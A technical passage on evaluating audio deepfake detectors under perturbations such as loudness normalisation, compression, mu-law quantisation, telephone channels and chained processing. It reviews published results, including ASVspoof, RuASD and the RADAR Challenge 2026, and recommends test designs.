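The ITU gives filter coefficients only for audio sampled at 48 kHz. At 16 kHz, the same coefficients would shift both filters to a third of their intended frequencies, so the program has to calculate new ones. A full-scale 997 Hz sine tone is a good check. It should read −3.01 LUFS, but it reads about 3 dB too high if the 48 kHz coefficients are used at 16 kHz.

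Programs that implement the standard don't always agree. Steinmetz and Reiss (2021) ran the ITU's test files through several of them, including their own, pyloudnorm. Pyloudnorm, libebur128 and Adobe Audition stayed within the permitted error of 0.1 LUFS. FFmpeg was off by 0.4 LUFS on the file that tests the relative gate. On the file that tests the absolute gate, loudness.py's result was 1.96 LUFS too low, probably because it mishandles blocks of total silence. Some synthesisers leave total silence in their pauses, so a bug like this could give spoofs a different gain from bona fide speech. The tester should measure every file with the same program and name that program in the report.

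### From loudness to gain

Loudness normalisation multiplies each sample by 10^(gain/20), where the gain in decibels is the target loudness minus the measured loudness. Raising a file from −27 to −16 LUFS takes a gain of 11 dB, which multiplies the samples by 10^0.55, or about 3.55. A peak of 0.4 then becomes 1.42, and saving the file as 16-bit audio clips every sample whose magnitude was originally above 0.28.

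This file peaks at 0.4, so it can be amplified by at most 1/0.4 = 2.5, or 8 dB, without clipping, which brings it to −19 LUFS. Shim and colleagues drew their loudness targets evenly between −31 and −13 LUFS, so this file would clip on a third of the draws. They do not mention a safeguard, so clipping may account for some of the effect they measured.

Every remedy for clipping has a cost.

| Remedy | Cost to the test |
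|---|---|
| Lower the target for all files | The test leaves out the louder levels typical of streaming services |
| Reduce the gain only for files that would clip | Those files miss the target, and the class with the higher peaks ends up quieter |
| Hold down the peaks with a limiter | The waveform changes shape, so the test no longer measures gain alone |
| Leave out files that would clip | One class may lose more recordings than the other |
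| Save as floating-point numbers, which can exceed 1 | Few real recordings arrive in this form, and some software will clip them on loading |

Lowering the loudness target for all files is usually the best choice, because it treats every recording alike and leaves the waveforms intact. If one or two unusual files would force the target very low, the tester can let them clip and report how many clipped in each class. If MP3 compression comes next, keeping peaks a decibel or two below an amplitude of 1 also helps, since the ITU warns that filtering and bit-rate reduction can raise them.

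### When a constant gain changes the score

Many detectors cancel a constant gain before they analyse anything. Rubio and colleagues, for example, divide each input recording by its largest absolute sample. If g is the gain, then

g·x / max|g·x| = x / max|x|

so the detector receives the same numbers whatever the gain. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, another common step, has the same effect.

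The LFCC-based GMM is mostly unaffected by gain, for a different reason. LFCCs are computed from the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, and a gain adds the same amount to every band. The transform that turns the bands into coefficients confines this shift to one coefficient, and the coefficients' rates of change stay the same. So at most one of the 60 numbers for each window changes, which is consistent with the GMM's tiny response to loudness in the configuration experiments.

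A network that reads raw waveforms without normalising them has no such protection. After a gain of 11 dB, its input filters produce values 3.55 times as large, and the later layers may respond differently because they were trained on recordings at other levels. This could explain why loudness affected one of the neural detectors in those experiments more than it affected the GMM.

Rounding can also alter a recording when its level changes. In a 16-bit file, the smallest step between sample values is 1/32,768. If the samples in a very quiet pause vary by only ±1 step, turning the file down by more than 6 dB rounds them all to zero, and faint room noise becomes digital silence. This matters little for the speech itself, but some detectors rely heavily on pauses. Turning a 16-bit file up by multiplying its samples by 3.55 leaves about 70% of the possible sample values unused, and a network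 that takes raw samples as input could in principle learn to recognise the gaps. Calculating in floating point doesn't prevent either effect if the final file has 16 bits.

### Level as a clue to the label

A dataset can contain an unintended loudness cue. Some speech generators scale every output to the same peak, whereas the peaks of human recordings vary with the speaker and the microphone. While building ASVspoof 5, Wang and colleagues tested how well a single measurement of level could separate bona fide speech from spoofs. The table gives the EERs in per cent for three spoofing systems before correction and for all the evaluation data after correction.

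| Measurement | A17 (text-to-speech) | A21 (text-to-speech) | A25 (voice conversion) | All, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak amplitude | 99.71 | 60.61 | 99.78 | 53.80 |
| Average energy | 96.32 | 88.26 | 86.87 | 51.60 |

The EERs are high because the test treated a higher level as evidence of bona fide speech, and these spoofs were louder. If a higher level is treated as evidence of spoofing instead, the peak alone identifies A17 with an EER of 0.29%, lower than that of most detectors. A17 and A25 had scaled their output to a peak of exactly 1.0.

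The organisers corrected this by scaling every recording, real or fake, to a peak of 1.0. They then trimmed the silence at both ends and cut out a stretch of between 4 and 10 seconds. Rubio and colleagues describe the correction as normalising energy, but the organisers scaled only the peak, because energy distributions were already similar for real and fake recordings after the other steps. This may not be true of another dataset, so anyone who equalises peaks should measure energy afterwards.

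Wang and colleagues applied the correction to the development and evaluation sets but not to the training set, to encourage developers to find methods that avoid shortcuts. A detector trained on the uncorrected set can therefore learn to treat loud recordings as fake, although level carries almost no information about whether speech is fake in the evaluation set. Rubio and colleagues compared the distributions of 11 acoustic measurements in bona fide and spoofed speech. Adding the ASVspoof 5 training data to the 2019 data widened the differences between the classes for some measurements of energy, so more data made this shortcut stronger. A developer can remove the cue by scaling the training recordings in the same way, or by applying random gains to both classes to hide the original levels.

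Other researchers have handled level in their datasets in similar ways. For *STOPA*, Firc, Chhibber and colleagues (2025) made about 700,000 spoofs with 13 synthesis systems to study how to trace a fake to its source. In this task, a fixed peak level could reveal which synthesiser made a clip, rather than whether the clip is fake. They checked peak amplitude, energy, silence and duration for shortcuts, removed any constant offset from each waveform, normalised its amplitude and trimmed silence at the ends. They do not report how well level alone identified a synthesiser before or after these steps, so the size of the original problem is unclear.

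*The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech* (2022) describes recordings in which fake segments replace parts of real speech, or the reverse. A jump in volume at the join would reveal the fake. The paper uses the ITU's software for active speech level to bring all the original recordings, real and fake, to −26 dB relative to the overload point before cutting them.

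Checking a finished dataset for a level cue is easy. *AffectDF* (2026), a benchmark of emotionally expressive fakes, applies logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, to eight measurements, including average level, peak amplitude and the share of clipped samples. The EER on the benchmark's test set was 53.16%, close to chance, so these measurements were of little use for telling real speech from fake. The same classifier did better on ASVspoof 2019.

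However, a result near 50% does not rule out a leak. If every spoof peaked at exactly 0.65 and the peaks of real speech ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, neither a single threshold nor logistic regression could isolate the spoofs, but a neural network could. A histogram of each measurement for each class would show the spike at 0.65.

### What dynamic range compression does to detectors

A compressor turns down the loud parts of a recording and then usually turns up the whole recording. For example, a compressor with a threshold of −20 dB and a ratio of 4:1 reduces a peak at 0 dB to −15 dB. If it then adds 10 dB, the peak ends at −5 dB and background noise at −60 dB rises to −50 dB. The gap between the peak and the noise shrinks from 60 to 45 dB. A constant gain cannot change this gap, and an input normalisation step cannot restore it.

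Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, tested how loudness normalisation affects three detectors, each combining the pre-trained speech model WavLM with a different classifier (AASIST, CA-MHFA or SLS). They had first examined 100 ASVspoof 5 recordings by hand and noticed that most of the confident errors involved heavily compressed files, in which even strong speech sounds had "flat" energy. To imitate this, they turned down everything above −20 dB in the full evaluation set, both real and fake, and added 10 dB to each recording.

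They kept each detector's threshold where the two error rates had been equal on unaltered audio. The table gives all rates in per cent.

| Detector | EER, unaltered | EER, compressed | Spoofs accepted at the old threshold | Bona fide rejected at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 4.06 | 6.78 | 4.61 | 8.38 |
| CA-MHFA | 5.26 | 7.67 | 3.86 | 11.93 |
| SLS | 3.98 | 7.32 | 4.18 | 9.82 |

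Each detector rejected more than twice as much bona fide speech as before, while its false acceptances changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The EERs show that detection became worse, but not that almost all of the increase in errors came from rejecting real speakers. A bank that kept its old threshold would turn away many more honest callers whose speech had passed through a compressor.

Staněk and colleagues conclude that the detectors mistake flattened energy and raised background noise for signs of synthesis. The direction of the errors supports this explanation, but the experiment changed the dynamics and the level together, without testing the 10 dB gain separately. Clipping may also have contributed. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 had already scaled the recordings to a peak of 1.0, so with the 10 dB gain, a compression ratio gentler than 2:1 would push the loudest samples above full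 scale. Staněk and colleagues don't state the ratio. The detectors were trained with noise, filtering and mu-law but not dynamic range compression, so adding it to the training might prevent some of the errors.

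## Applying mu-law quantisation

Digital telephone networks in North America and Japan encode speech with mu-law, and most other countries use a similar method called A-law. ITU Recommendation G.711 defines both. To simulate mu-law, a tester compresses each sample, rounds it and expands it again.

### The formulas and two worked samples

Compression turns a sample x, between −1 and 1, into

y = sign(x) · ln(1 + μ|x|) / ln(1 + μ)

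with μ = 255. The logarithm stretches small values apart and squeezes large ones together. The program then rounds y to the nearest of 255 evenly spaced levels between −1 and 1, which are 1/127 apart. Expansion reverses the compression:

x′ = sign(y) · ((1 + μ)^|y| − 1) / μ

Only the rounding loses information. Here are the steps for a quiet sample and a loud one.

| Step | Quiet sample | Loud sample |
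|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Compressed | 0.2285 | 0.8757 |
| Compressed, in units of 1/127 | 29.02 | 111.21 |
| Rounded | 29 | 111 |
| Expanded | 0.00999 | 0.495 |

Ordinary 8-bit rounding, one of the alterations Li and colleagues used, has evenly spaced levels 1/128 apart. It leaves a sample value of 0.5 unchanged but rounds 0.01 to about 0.0078, an error of 22%.

The quiet sample's error was somewhat low because the sample happened to lie close to a level. The gap between neighbouring mu-law levels is about 4.4% of the sample's size plus 0.00017. The error can reach half that gap, which is about 3% (0.0003) for a sample of 0.01 and 2.2% (0.011) for a sample of 0.5.

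If a program spreads 256 levels evenly between −1 and 1, none of them is at zero, so digital silence decodes to a small constant, about three 16-bit quantisation steps. An odd number of levels avoids this.

### How the error differs from white noise

Since the error grows with the sample's magnitude, the SNR stays nearly constant over a wide range of levels. The table gives approximate values for three recordings, with level measured as the root mean square (the square root of the average power).

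| Root mean square | SNR with mu-law | SNR with ordinary 8-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38 dB | 33 dB |
| 0.01 | 36 dB | 13 dB |
| 0.001 | 25 dB | Almost every sample becomes zero |

At normal speech levels, the error from mu-law quantisation is about as strong as the mildest white noise that testers use. White noise stays equally strong in pauses, but the mu-law error rises and falls with the voice and nearly disappears when the speaker stops. Mu-law can even remove noise from pauses, because it rounds 16-bit samples that are only one or two steps from zero to exactly zero, which turns extremely faint room noise into digital silence.

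A detector that relies on the content of pauses may therefore fail under white noise but work well under mu-law. AASIST with RawBoost fits this pattern. In the configuration experiments, adding noise to the test set hurt it far more than mu-law did, although this could also be because the two perturbations differed in strength.

### The same trace in every file

Mu-law quantisation has no setting comparable to the bit rate in MP3 compression, the SNR of white noise or the target in loudness normalisation. Sahidullah and colleagues describe it as a deterministic operation without parameters. Running it twice on the same file gives the same result as running it once, which is a useful check on the code.

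If the tester applies mu-law at 16 kHz and changes nothing afterwards, every altered file contains at most 255 different sample values, always from the same list. A clean 16-bit recording of speech usually contains thousands. A short script that counts the distinct values could therefore tell altered files from clean ones almost perfectly, without analysing the speech.

Mu-law is an unusually regular cue when a tester alters only one class, because it has no setting that varies between files. White noise drawn between 0 and 30 dB leaves an obvious trace in some files and a faint one in others, so the detector has to learn a cue of varying strength. The GMM in the configuration experiments learned the mu-law cue almost perfectly, but AASIST with RawBoost was unaffected by it, so even a trace that a trivial program can find need not influence a detector.

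A one-class test with mu-law also covers only one strength of quantisation. A detector that passes might still learn to use coarser quantisation as a cue, and a failure does not show how mild the quantisation must be before the cue stops working. Testers can cover a range by drawing μ or the number of levels at random for each file, but the result is then no longer the telephone standard.

Mu-law quantisation leaves quiet recordings with a lower SNR than loud ones, so if a dataset's spoofs are much louder than its bona fide speech, the same settings will degrade the bona fide speech more. The effect is small at ordinary levels but can be large for very quiet files.

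### Quantisation and the telephone band

G.711 calls use a sampling rate of 8 kHz, so speech loses everything above 4 kHz before quantisation. Applying mu-law directly to 16 kHz audio quantises it without removing those higher frequencies.

Published results labelled "mu-law" can refer to the encoding alone or to a complete call. Sahidullah and colleagues describe only the encoding, so their files presumably kept the full bandwidth. The mu-law condition in ASVspoof 2021 sends speech through a complete internet call at 8 kHz. An EER from one of these tests does little to predict the EER on the other.

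Other researchers imitate the telephone by limiting the frequency band, without quantising. *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* (2026) uses a filter that passes only 300 to 3,400 Hz, and *SONAR* (2025) lowers the sampling rate of the test recordings in steps from 16 to 4 kHz. The SONAR detector's EER rose at every step, from about 6% to nearly 50%. Sampling at 4 kHz keeps only sound below 2 kHz, a much harsher limit than a telephone's. In both studies, further training on audio altered in the same way recovered most of the lost performance.

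Rubio and colleagues reduced recordings to 8 kHz without any codec and measured the detection cost at a fixed threshold. The effect on ASVspoof 2019 varied greatly between their five detectors, all built on XLS-R:

| Training data and augmentation | Cost on clean audio | Change, spoofs only at 8 kHz | Change, both classes at 8 kHz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, RawBoost, XLS-R kept fixed | 0.109 | −23% | +306% |
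| 2019, RawBoost | 0.004 | −28% | +25% |
| 2019, wide mix of augmentations | 0.203 | +3% | +5% |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, RawBoost | 0.006 | +5% | +284% |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5, wide mix | 0.261 | +2% | +29% |

In the two worst cases, reducing only the spoofs to 8 kHz hardly raised the cost or lowered it, so the higher cost came from rejected bona fide speech. The wide mix of augmentations included simulated telephone codecs, which probably explains why the costs of detectors trained with it changed so little. The percentages need careful reading because even after an increase of 284%, the fourth detector's cost was only about 0.023, far below the clean cost of either detector trained with the wide mix.

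### ASVspoof 2021 by channel

The logical access task of the 2021 challenge is the main source of results on real telephone channels. Liu and colleagues sent bona fide and spoofed recordings through an internet telephone exchange, some within a local network and others from France to Italy or Singapore. The route had little effect on the detectors' performance. For the public telephone network, they placed calls from a smartphone in Spain and recorded them at the other end through a mu-law codec, so this condition also includes mu-law, applied after whatever unknown codecs the network used.

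Each channel has the same balance of speakers and spoofing algorithms, so differences between channels come from the encoding and transmission. The ten best entries did worse on the narrowband channels (8 kHz) than on the wideband ones (16 kHz), which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that high frequencies matter for detection. The old mobile phone codec GSM and the public telephone network were the hardest narrowband channels. These comparisons use a measure that combines the detector's errors with those of a speaker verification system.

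The loss in detection performance also depends on the spoofing method. For A18, a voice conversion system that was already hard to detect, the median cost rose from about 0.4 without a codec to about 0.7 with GSM and over 0.8 on the public telephone network.

Two studies from 2026 give EERs for each channel. Jung, Kim and Kim tested the model that also appears in the MP3 results. Sukhdeve and colleagues tested an AASIST network they had retrained and their own classifier based on 36 acoustic measurements. All three systems were trained only on clean speech. The table gives EERs in per cent, with the standard deviation over three runs for Jung, Kim and Kim's model.

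| Channel | Sampling rate | Bit rate (kbps) | Jung, Kim and Kim | AASIST | 36 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No codec | 16 kHz | 250 | 4.0 ± 1.2 | 23.7 | 18.0 |
| G.722 | 16 kHz | 64 | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 26.0 | 18.2 |
| Opus | 16 kHz | 16 | 26.2 ± 7.4 | 36.8 | 20.8 |
| A-law | 8 kHz | 64 | 14.6 ± 5.1 | 23.9 | 25.0 |
| Mu-law | 8 kHz | 64 | 15.0 ± 5.0 | 24.5 | 28.1 |
| Public telephone network | 8 kHz | Unknown, then 64 | 32.5 ± 13.8 | 46.7 | 31.1 |
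| GSM | 8 kHz | 13 | 41.9 ± 10.2 | 35.8 | 24.1 |

For Jung, Kim and Kim's model, mu-law and A-law each raised the EER by about 11 percentage points, and the two results are indistinguishable given the spread between runs. G.722, which has the same bit rate but keeps the high frequencies, raised it by less than two points. This suggests that losing the high frequencies causes much of the increase under mu-law, but G.722 also encodes speech differently, so the comparison is not conclusive.

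Opus is an exception to the rule that narrowband is harder. It keeps the full band but degraded this model and AASIST more than mu-law did, probably because it uses only a quarter as many bits. Only the classifier with 36 measurements did worse on every narrowband channel than on every wideband one.

The AASIST column is hard to interpret. Sukhdeve and colleagues attribute its EER of 23.7% without a codec to unfamiliar spoofs, but the 2021 spoofs come from the same 13 algorithms as the 2019 test set, on which the same network had an EER of 1.73%. Jung, Kim and Kim's model had an EER of 2.95% on the 2019 test set and 4.0% on the 2021 recordings without a codec, the small increase one would expect. Something else must have gone wrong for AASIST, and its mu-law EER of 24.5% mostly reflects that problem.

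### A control that isolates the quantisation

To find out how much of a mu-law result comes from rounding, a tester can make four versions of the same test set:

| Version | Resampled to 8 kHz and back | Mu-law |
|---|---|---|
| A | no | no |
| B | yes | no |
| C | yes, with mu-law applied at 8 kHz | yes |
| D | no | yes, at 16 kHz |

The difference between A and B is the effect of losing the high frequencies, and the difference between B and C is the effect of quantisation on a telephone band. Version D is useful because quantisation can have a different effect at 16 kHz, where the rounding error spreads over the whole range up to 8 kHz. Speech is weak in the upper half of that range, so the error may mask faint traces of synthesis there. In version C, those frequencies are already gone, and the error stays below 4 kHz.

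Versions B and C need the same resampling program and filter, and the tester should check that neither has shifted in time. All four versions should start from the same level, since the mu-law error depends on it. Real and fake speech should get the same treatment, because an empty band above 4 kHz is an even more obvious cue than having only 255 sample values.

No published study seems to have measured a detector's EER both on mu-law speech and on speech that was only resampled to 8 kHz and back. Sukhdeve and colleagues resampled speech this way without a codec, but did not report how it affected detection. The resampling shifted their average estimate of the lowest vocal tract resonance by about 29%, so they concluded that part of the damage on telephone channels comes from the lost frequency band.

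In *Impact of bandwidth and channel variation on presentation attack detection*, Delgado, Todisco and colleagues ran the nearest equivalent test, using A-law instead of mu-law. They tested two GMM detectors on the ASVspoof 2015 development set. One used LFCCs and the other used constant Q cepstral coefficients (CQCCs), which describe low frequencies in finer detail than high ones. They reduced the recordings to 8 kHz with a 300 to 3,400 Hz filter, retuned the features for the narrower band, and then applied simulated codecs. The EERs are in per cent.

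| Features | 16 kHz | 8 kHz, before retuning | 8 kHz, retuned | 8 kHz with A-law | 8 kHz with mobile codec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFCC | 0.11 | 1.64 | 1.44 | 6.05 | 11.09 |
| CQCC | 0.05 | 9.92 | 0.16 | 1.86 | 12.96 |

After retuning, A-law raised both detectors' error rates more than the loss of high frequencies had. For the LFCC detector, the narrower band added 1.3 percentage points and A-law another 4.6. In the 2021 data, by contrast, bandwidth seemed to matter more when G.722 was compared with mu-law.

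The experiment doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of quantisation. The A-law version also went through a telephone filter that visibly changed the spectrum, especially at its edges. Delgado and colleagues don't state whether the GMMs for that test were trained on coded speech. If the GMMs were trained only on uncoded 8 kHz speech, some of the 4.6 points would reflect the mismatch between training and test. They also chose the retuned settings on the same recordings they tested, which makes the 8 kHz results look a little better than they would on new data and so exaggerates how much A-law appears to worsen detection.

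## Combining perturbations and keeping the test separate from training

Testing one perturbation at a time shows how each affects a detector, but real recordings usually go through several. For example, someone might record a voice message in a noisy kitchen, trim the silence from both ends and send it through an app that evens out the volume and compresses the file. A friend then posts it on a website, which compresses it again. The detector receives only the final file, in which each step has altered the output of the one before.

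### Why the order matters

Noise and MP3 compression can occur in either order. If the original recording was made in a noisy room, the encoder compresses speech and noise together. If somebody plays an MP3 in a noisy room and records it, the room adds noise to speech that the encoder has already degraded.

The two orders give different results because the encoder rounds values. In the MP3 example above, three neighbouring frequency lines have strengths of 40, 6 and 1, and the step size is 4. Suppose noise changes those strengths by +1, −1 and +2.

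| Processing | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 only | 43.6 | 4 | 0 |
| Noise, then MP3 | 43.6 | 4 | 4 |
| MP3, then noise | 44.6 | 3 | 2 |

If the noise is added first, the third line has a strength of 3, which is enough for the encoder to keep it and round it up to 4. If MP3 compression comes first, the encoder discards the speech in that line, so its final strength of 2 is all noise.

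A real encoder would also change the step size. Noise added before MP3 compression fills spectral lines that would otherwise be zero and take almost no bits to store. At a constant bit rate, the encoder then has to use larger steps, which quantise the speech more coarsely. Noise added after compression does not change how the speech is quantised, and it covers the holes that compression left in the spectrum.

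Some pairs of perturbations give the same result in either order. Turning a recording up and then adding noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB gives the same waveform as adding the noise first and then turning up the mixture. The order does matter for gain and mu-law quantisation, because the mu-law error depends on the level of the recording.

There are 24 possible orders for applying four perturbations, too many to test. A tester can usually follow the order in which a typical recording is altered, first by the room and microphone, then by editing, then by encoding and transmission.

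### Noise followed by a codec

Lysikova, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing*, tested nine publicly available detectors on short chains of perturbations. Their benchmark, RuASD, contains spoofs from 37 Russian-language speech generators and real speech from ten collections. For each condition, they drew 3,000 recordings of both classes. They added background sound from MUSAN, a public collection of noise, music and speech, then encoded and decoded the result. The table gives EERs as fractions, so 0.143 means 14.3%.

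| Detector | Clean | MP3 | AMR | Mu-law | Noise | Noise, then MP3 | Noise, then AMR | Noise, then mu-law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCM-ADD | 0.143 | 0.187 | 0.372 | 0.261 | 0.292 | 0.296 | 0.476 | 0.373 |
| Arena-1B | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.133 | 0.330 | 0.446 | 0.372 | 0.264 | 0.402 |
| Arena-500M | 0.199 | 0.171 | 0.147 | 0.238 | 0.360 | 0.291 | 0.235 | 0.304 |
| SLS with XLS-R | 0.221 | 0.475 | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.481 | 0.476 | 0.481 | 0.497 |
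| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 0.228 | 0.270 | 0.212 | 0.234 | 0.292 | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.282 |
| AASIST3 | 0.231 | 0.239 | 0.373 | 0.463 | 0.458 | 0.448 | 0.441 | 0.502 |
| Nes2Net | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.378 | 0.449 | 0.440 | 0.437 | 0.448 | 0.480 |
| ResCapsGuard | 0.323 | 0.318 | 0.272 | 0.325 | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.269 | 0.316 |
| Res2TCNGuard | 0.373 | 0.322 | 0.271 | 0.333 | 0.330 | 0.327 | 0.286 | 0.319 |

Compared with noise alone, applying MP3 after noise lowered the EER or raised it by at most 0.004. Applying AMR, a mobile phone codec, after noise raised TCM-ADD's EER from 0.292 to 0.476, which is nearly chance, but lowered Arena-1B's from 0.446 to 0.264. AMR therefore reversed the ranking of the two detectors, since TCM-ADD was clearly better under noise alone. One possible reason is that Arena-1B relies on low frequencies, where speech stands out from the noise, so it improves when the codec removes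 the higher ones.

Each condition uses its own 3,000 recordings, so Lysikova and colleagues advise comparing detectors within a condition, not across conditions. Chance alone should move an EER of this size by only one or two hundredths, but the clean and altered sets may also differ in other ways. Res2TCNGuard's EER is highest on clean audio, which would mean that every perturbation improved its performance. The clean score covers the whole collection, so clean copies of the same 3,000 recordings would have been a better baseline. SLS is near chance in every altered condition, even with the mildest codecs, which looks more like a processing fault than sensitivity to codecs.

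Adding room reverberation before the noise pushed five of the nine detectors to within 0.03 of chance. Res2TCNGuard then had the lowest EER, at 0.324, although it was the worst detector on clean audio. Lysikova and colleagues conclude that rankings on clean audio do not predict robustness. That is true here, but Res2TCNGuard is still not much use, because it is wrong about a third of the time in every condition.

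The noise always came before the codec in these tests, so they do not show how much the reverse order would matter.

### The RADAR Challenge 2026

*RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with much longer chains of perturbations. The same steps come in the same order for every recording, real or fake, and each step is applied or skipped at random. The organisers made one pipeline for the development data, on which teams could tune their detectors, and a harsher one for the evaluation data, which decided the ranking.

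| Step | Development data | Evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| Trim silence | 50% chance; removes 30–80% at the start, 30–90% at the end | 75%; removes 50–100% at both ends |
| Room reverberation | 25%; MIT collection of room responses | 20%; Aachen collection, simulated and synthetic rooms |
| Pad with zeros | 50%; up to 250 ms at the start, 400 ms at the end | 20%; up to 400 ms and 500 ms |
| Background sound | 25%; noise at 15–25 dB SNR or music at 12–22 dB | 20%; music at 8–20 dB |
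| Sound effects | – | 20%; 4–12 dB SNR |
| Limit to 300–3,400 Hz | – | 10% |
| Dynamic range compression | 15% | 20% |
| Fade in and out | 25%; 20–80 ms in, 50–150 ms out | 20%; same lengths |
| Peak normalisation | 60%; −12 to 1 dBFS | 100%; same range |
| Loudness normalisation | – | 20%; −18 to −14 LUFS |
| Resample to 8 kHz and back | – | 10% |
| Codec | Opus 50%, 32–128 kbps; MP3 30%, 64–160 kbps | 50% for one of Opus (24–96 kbps), MP3 (48–128) or AAC (64–96) |
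| Streaming dropouts | – | 10%; 10–40 ms frames, 2–8% chance of entering a dropout |
| Change of speed | – | 10%; factor of 0.95–1.05 |

Levels in dBFS are decibels relative to the largest possible sample value. The upper limit of 1 dBFS is probably a misprint for −1, since a peak above 0 dBFS would clip. Loudness normalisation comes after peak normalisation and overrides it, since both apply a constant gain. Speech at −14 LUFS can easily have peaks above full scale, and no later step lowers them.

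The development data has 10,573 real recordings from LibriTTS and 33,461 spoofs from six generators. LibriTTS is made from MP3 audiobooks, so its real speech had MP3 traces before the pipeline started. The evaluation data has 50,000 real recordings and 52,726 spoofs from ten generators. It covers English, Singapore English, Mandarin, Taiwanese Mandarin, Japanese and Vietnamese.

### Choosing the chances and ranges

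Adding up the RADAR percentages gives an average of 3.3 steps per recording in the development data and about 4 in the evaluation data. If the draws are independent, only about 1.3% of the development recordings, some 550 files, go through no steps at all. Every evaluation recording goes through at least one, because peak normalisation applies to all of them. A tester who wants a clean baseline therefore has to set recordings aside or score clean copies.

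When perturbations are chosen at random, few recordings receive any particular combination. If the evaluation pipeline picks its three codecs equally often, about 17,000 of the 102,726 recordings are compressed with MP3. About 3,400 of those also have background music, and only about 340 have both music and 8 kHz resampling. A tester who needs an EER for one combination should fix the number of recordings in advance.

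Drawing each perturbation independently can also produce unlikely processing sequences. In RADAR, a recording reduced to 8 kHz may then go through AAC, although real phone calls use other codecs. Only 1% of recordings get both the telephone filter and the 8 kHz resampling. Drawing a scenario first, such as a phone call or a social media post, and then its settings would keep the steps consistent.

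Testers can sensibly base the range of each setting on what phones, apps and websites use. Settings that are mild on their own can be severe together, so the tester should check sound quality at the end of the chain, not after each step. A small pilot with two or three detectors also helps show whether the test is too hard. If all of them perform at chance, as most detectors did on RuASD with reverberation and noise, the test cannot rank them.

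The tester should log the settings used for each recording, so that they can later work out which step caused the errors. Luong and colleagues have so far published only overall results, but they plan to break them down by condition.

### RADAR's results

The baseline was the XLS-R and AASIST detector released by Tak and colleagues, who had trained it on ASVspoof 2019 with RawBoost. Teams had to beat it on the development data to enter the evaluation phase. The table gives EERs in per cent.

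| System | Development EER | Development rank | Evaluation EER | Evaluation rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1.27 | 1 | 5.67 | 2 |
| Team B | 4.46 | 2 | 9.05 | 4 |
| Team C | 4.63 | 3 | 5.10 | 1 |
| Team J | 16.03 | 10 | 8.04 | 3 |
| Baseline | 37.71 | – | 42.6 | – |

Training with RawBoost evidently did not prepare the baseline for these chains, although unfamiliar generators and languages must account for part of its error. The best teams did far better, so the task is possible.

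Team A's EER more than quadrupled from the development phase to the evaluation phase, while Team J's halved. Each team could submit scores twice a day during the 11-day development phase, so it could adjust its detector to the development data up to 22 times. A good development score may partly reflect that tuning. The evaluation data also introduced new languages, voices, generators and perturbations together, so the results don't show which of these changed the teams' ranking.

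Training and test recordings can also come from the same collection. Teams could train on any public data outside the development set, and 51% of the real speech in the evaluation data came from Common Voice, a public collection that many of them had probably used. A detector trained on a collection of real speech may label other recordings from it as real because they sound similar. Luong and colleagues added other sources partly for this reason.

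### Two doubts about heavily processed speech

The organisers doubt that their simulation matches what happens online, because platforms and editing apps use private processing chains that are hard to copy. One remedy is to upload a sample of recordings to a few real services, download them again and compare the detector's errors on these with its errors on the simulated versions.

They also question whether real speech should always keep its bona fide label, however heavily it is processed, because severe processing may add artefacts that overlap with those of synthesis. For simplicity, they kept every original label.

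It seems right to keep labelling real speech as bona fide after MP3 compression, added noise or a phone line, but researchers disagree about how to label real speech rebuilt by neural codecs. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026) measures how much the choice matters. A detector trained on spoofs from codec-based generators had an EER of 10.67% when the real test speech was ordinary. When the researchers replaced that speech with versions rebuilt by neural codecs and still labelled them bona fide, the EER rose to 22.06%. If the rebuilt speech were labelled fake instead, many of those extra errors would count as correct answers. A tester can avoid the dispute by reporting results for neural codecs separately.

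### Augmentation and held-out conditions

Developers can make a detector more tolerant of perturbations by altering its training recordings, if they alter real and fake speech in the same way. Otherwise the detector may learn a shortcut, as AASIST did with noise even when trained with RawBoost.

Augmentation also changes how test results should be interpreted. If a developer trains and tests a detector with MP3 at 32 to 128 kbps, a low EER shows that the detector has learned to handle those conditions. It provides little evidence about performance on AAC, or on MP3 at 16 kbps.

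The solution is to hold some conditions back. If the training recordings have MP3 at 32 to 128 kbps and white noise at 15 to 30 dB, the test could include these groups:

| Test recordings | Example | What the EER measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No perturbation | Whether augmentation hurt ordinary performance |
| Same types, same ranges | MP3 at 64 kbps, white noise at 20 dB | Whether the detector learned the recipe |
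| Same types, new ranges | MP3 at 16 kbps, white noise at 5 dB | Tolerance of stronger damage |
| New types | AAC, street noise, dynamic range compression | Tolerance of unfamiliar damage |
| New chains | Street noise, then AAC | Tolerance of unfamiliar combinations |

The test should also use different noise clips and room responses from those used in training, because a detector may recognise the ones it was trained with. RADAR's evaluation pipeline used different room responses from the development pipeline, but took its music from the same collection.

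The best test design holds out perturbations and spoofing algorithms separately, which ASVspoof 2021 did not do. Sukhdeve and colleagues note that each of its seven telephone conditions, one of which uses no codec, has 25,938 recordings. The difference between a detector's results on that condition and on another gives a rough measure of the channel's effect, because both contain the unfamiliar spoofs.

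A held-out condition stops being held out once it influences the design. If a developer picks the best of ten training recipes by their scores on AAC, they have used AAC to build the detector, even without training on any AAC files.

### What augmentation experiments have found

Li and colleagues further trained Wave2Vec2-BERT, the most robust of their ten detectors, on pitch shifts, speed changes, Opus and EnCodec. Its accuracy improved most under compression and also rose for pitch and speed changes. All four perturbations are among the 18 in their test, and they chose the four because detectors struggled with them there, yet they describe the result as better robustness to unseen distortions. Average accuracy over the other 14 perturbations would be a fairer measure.

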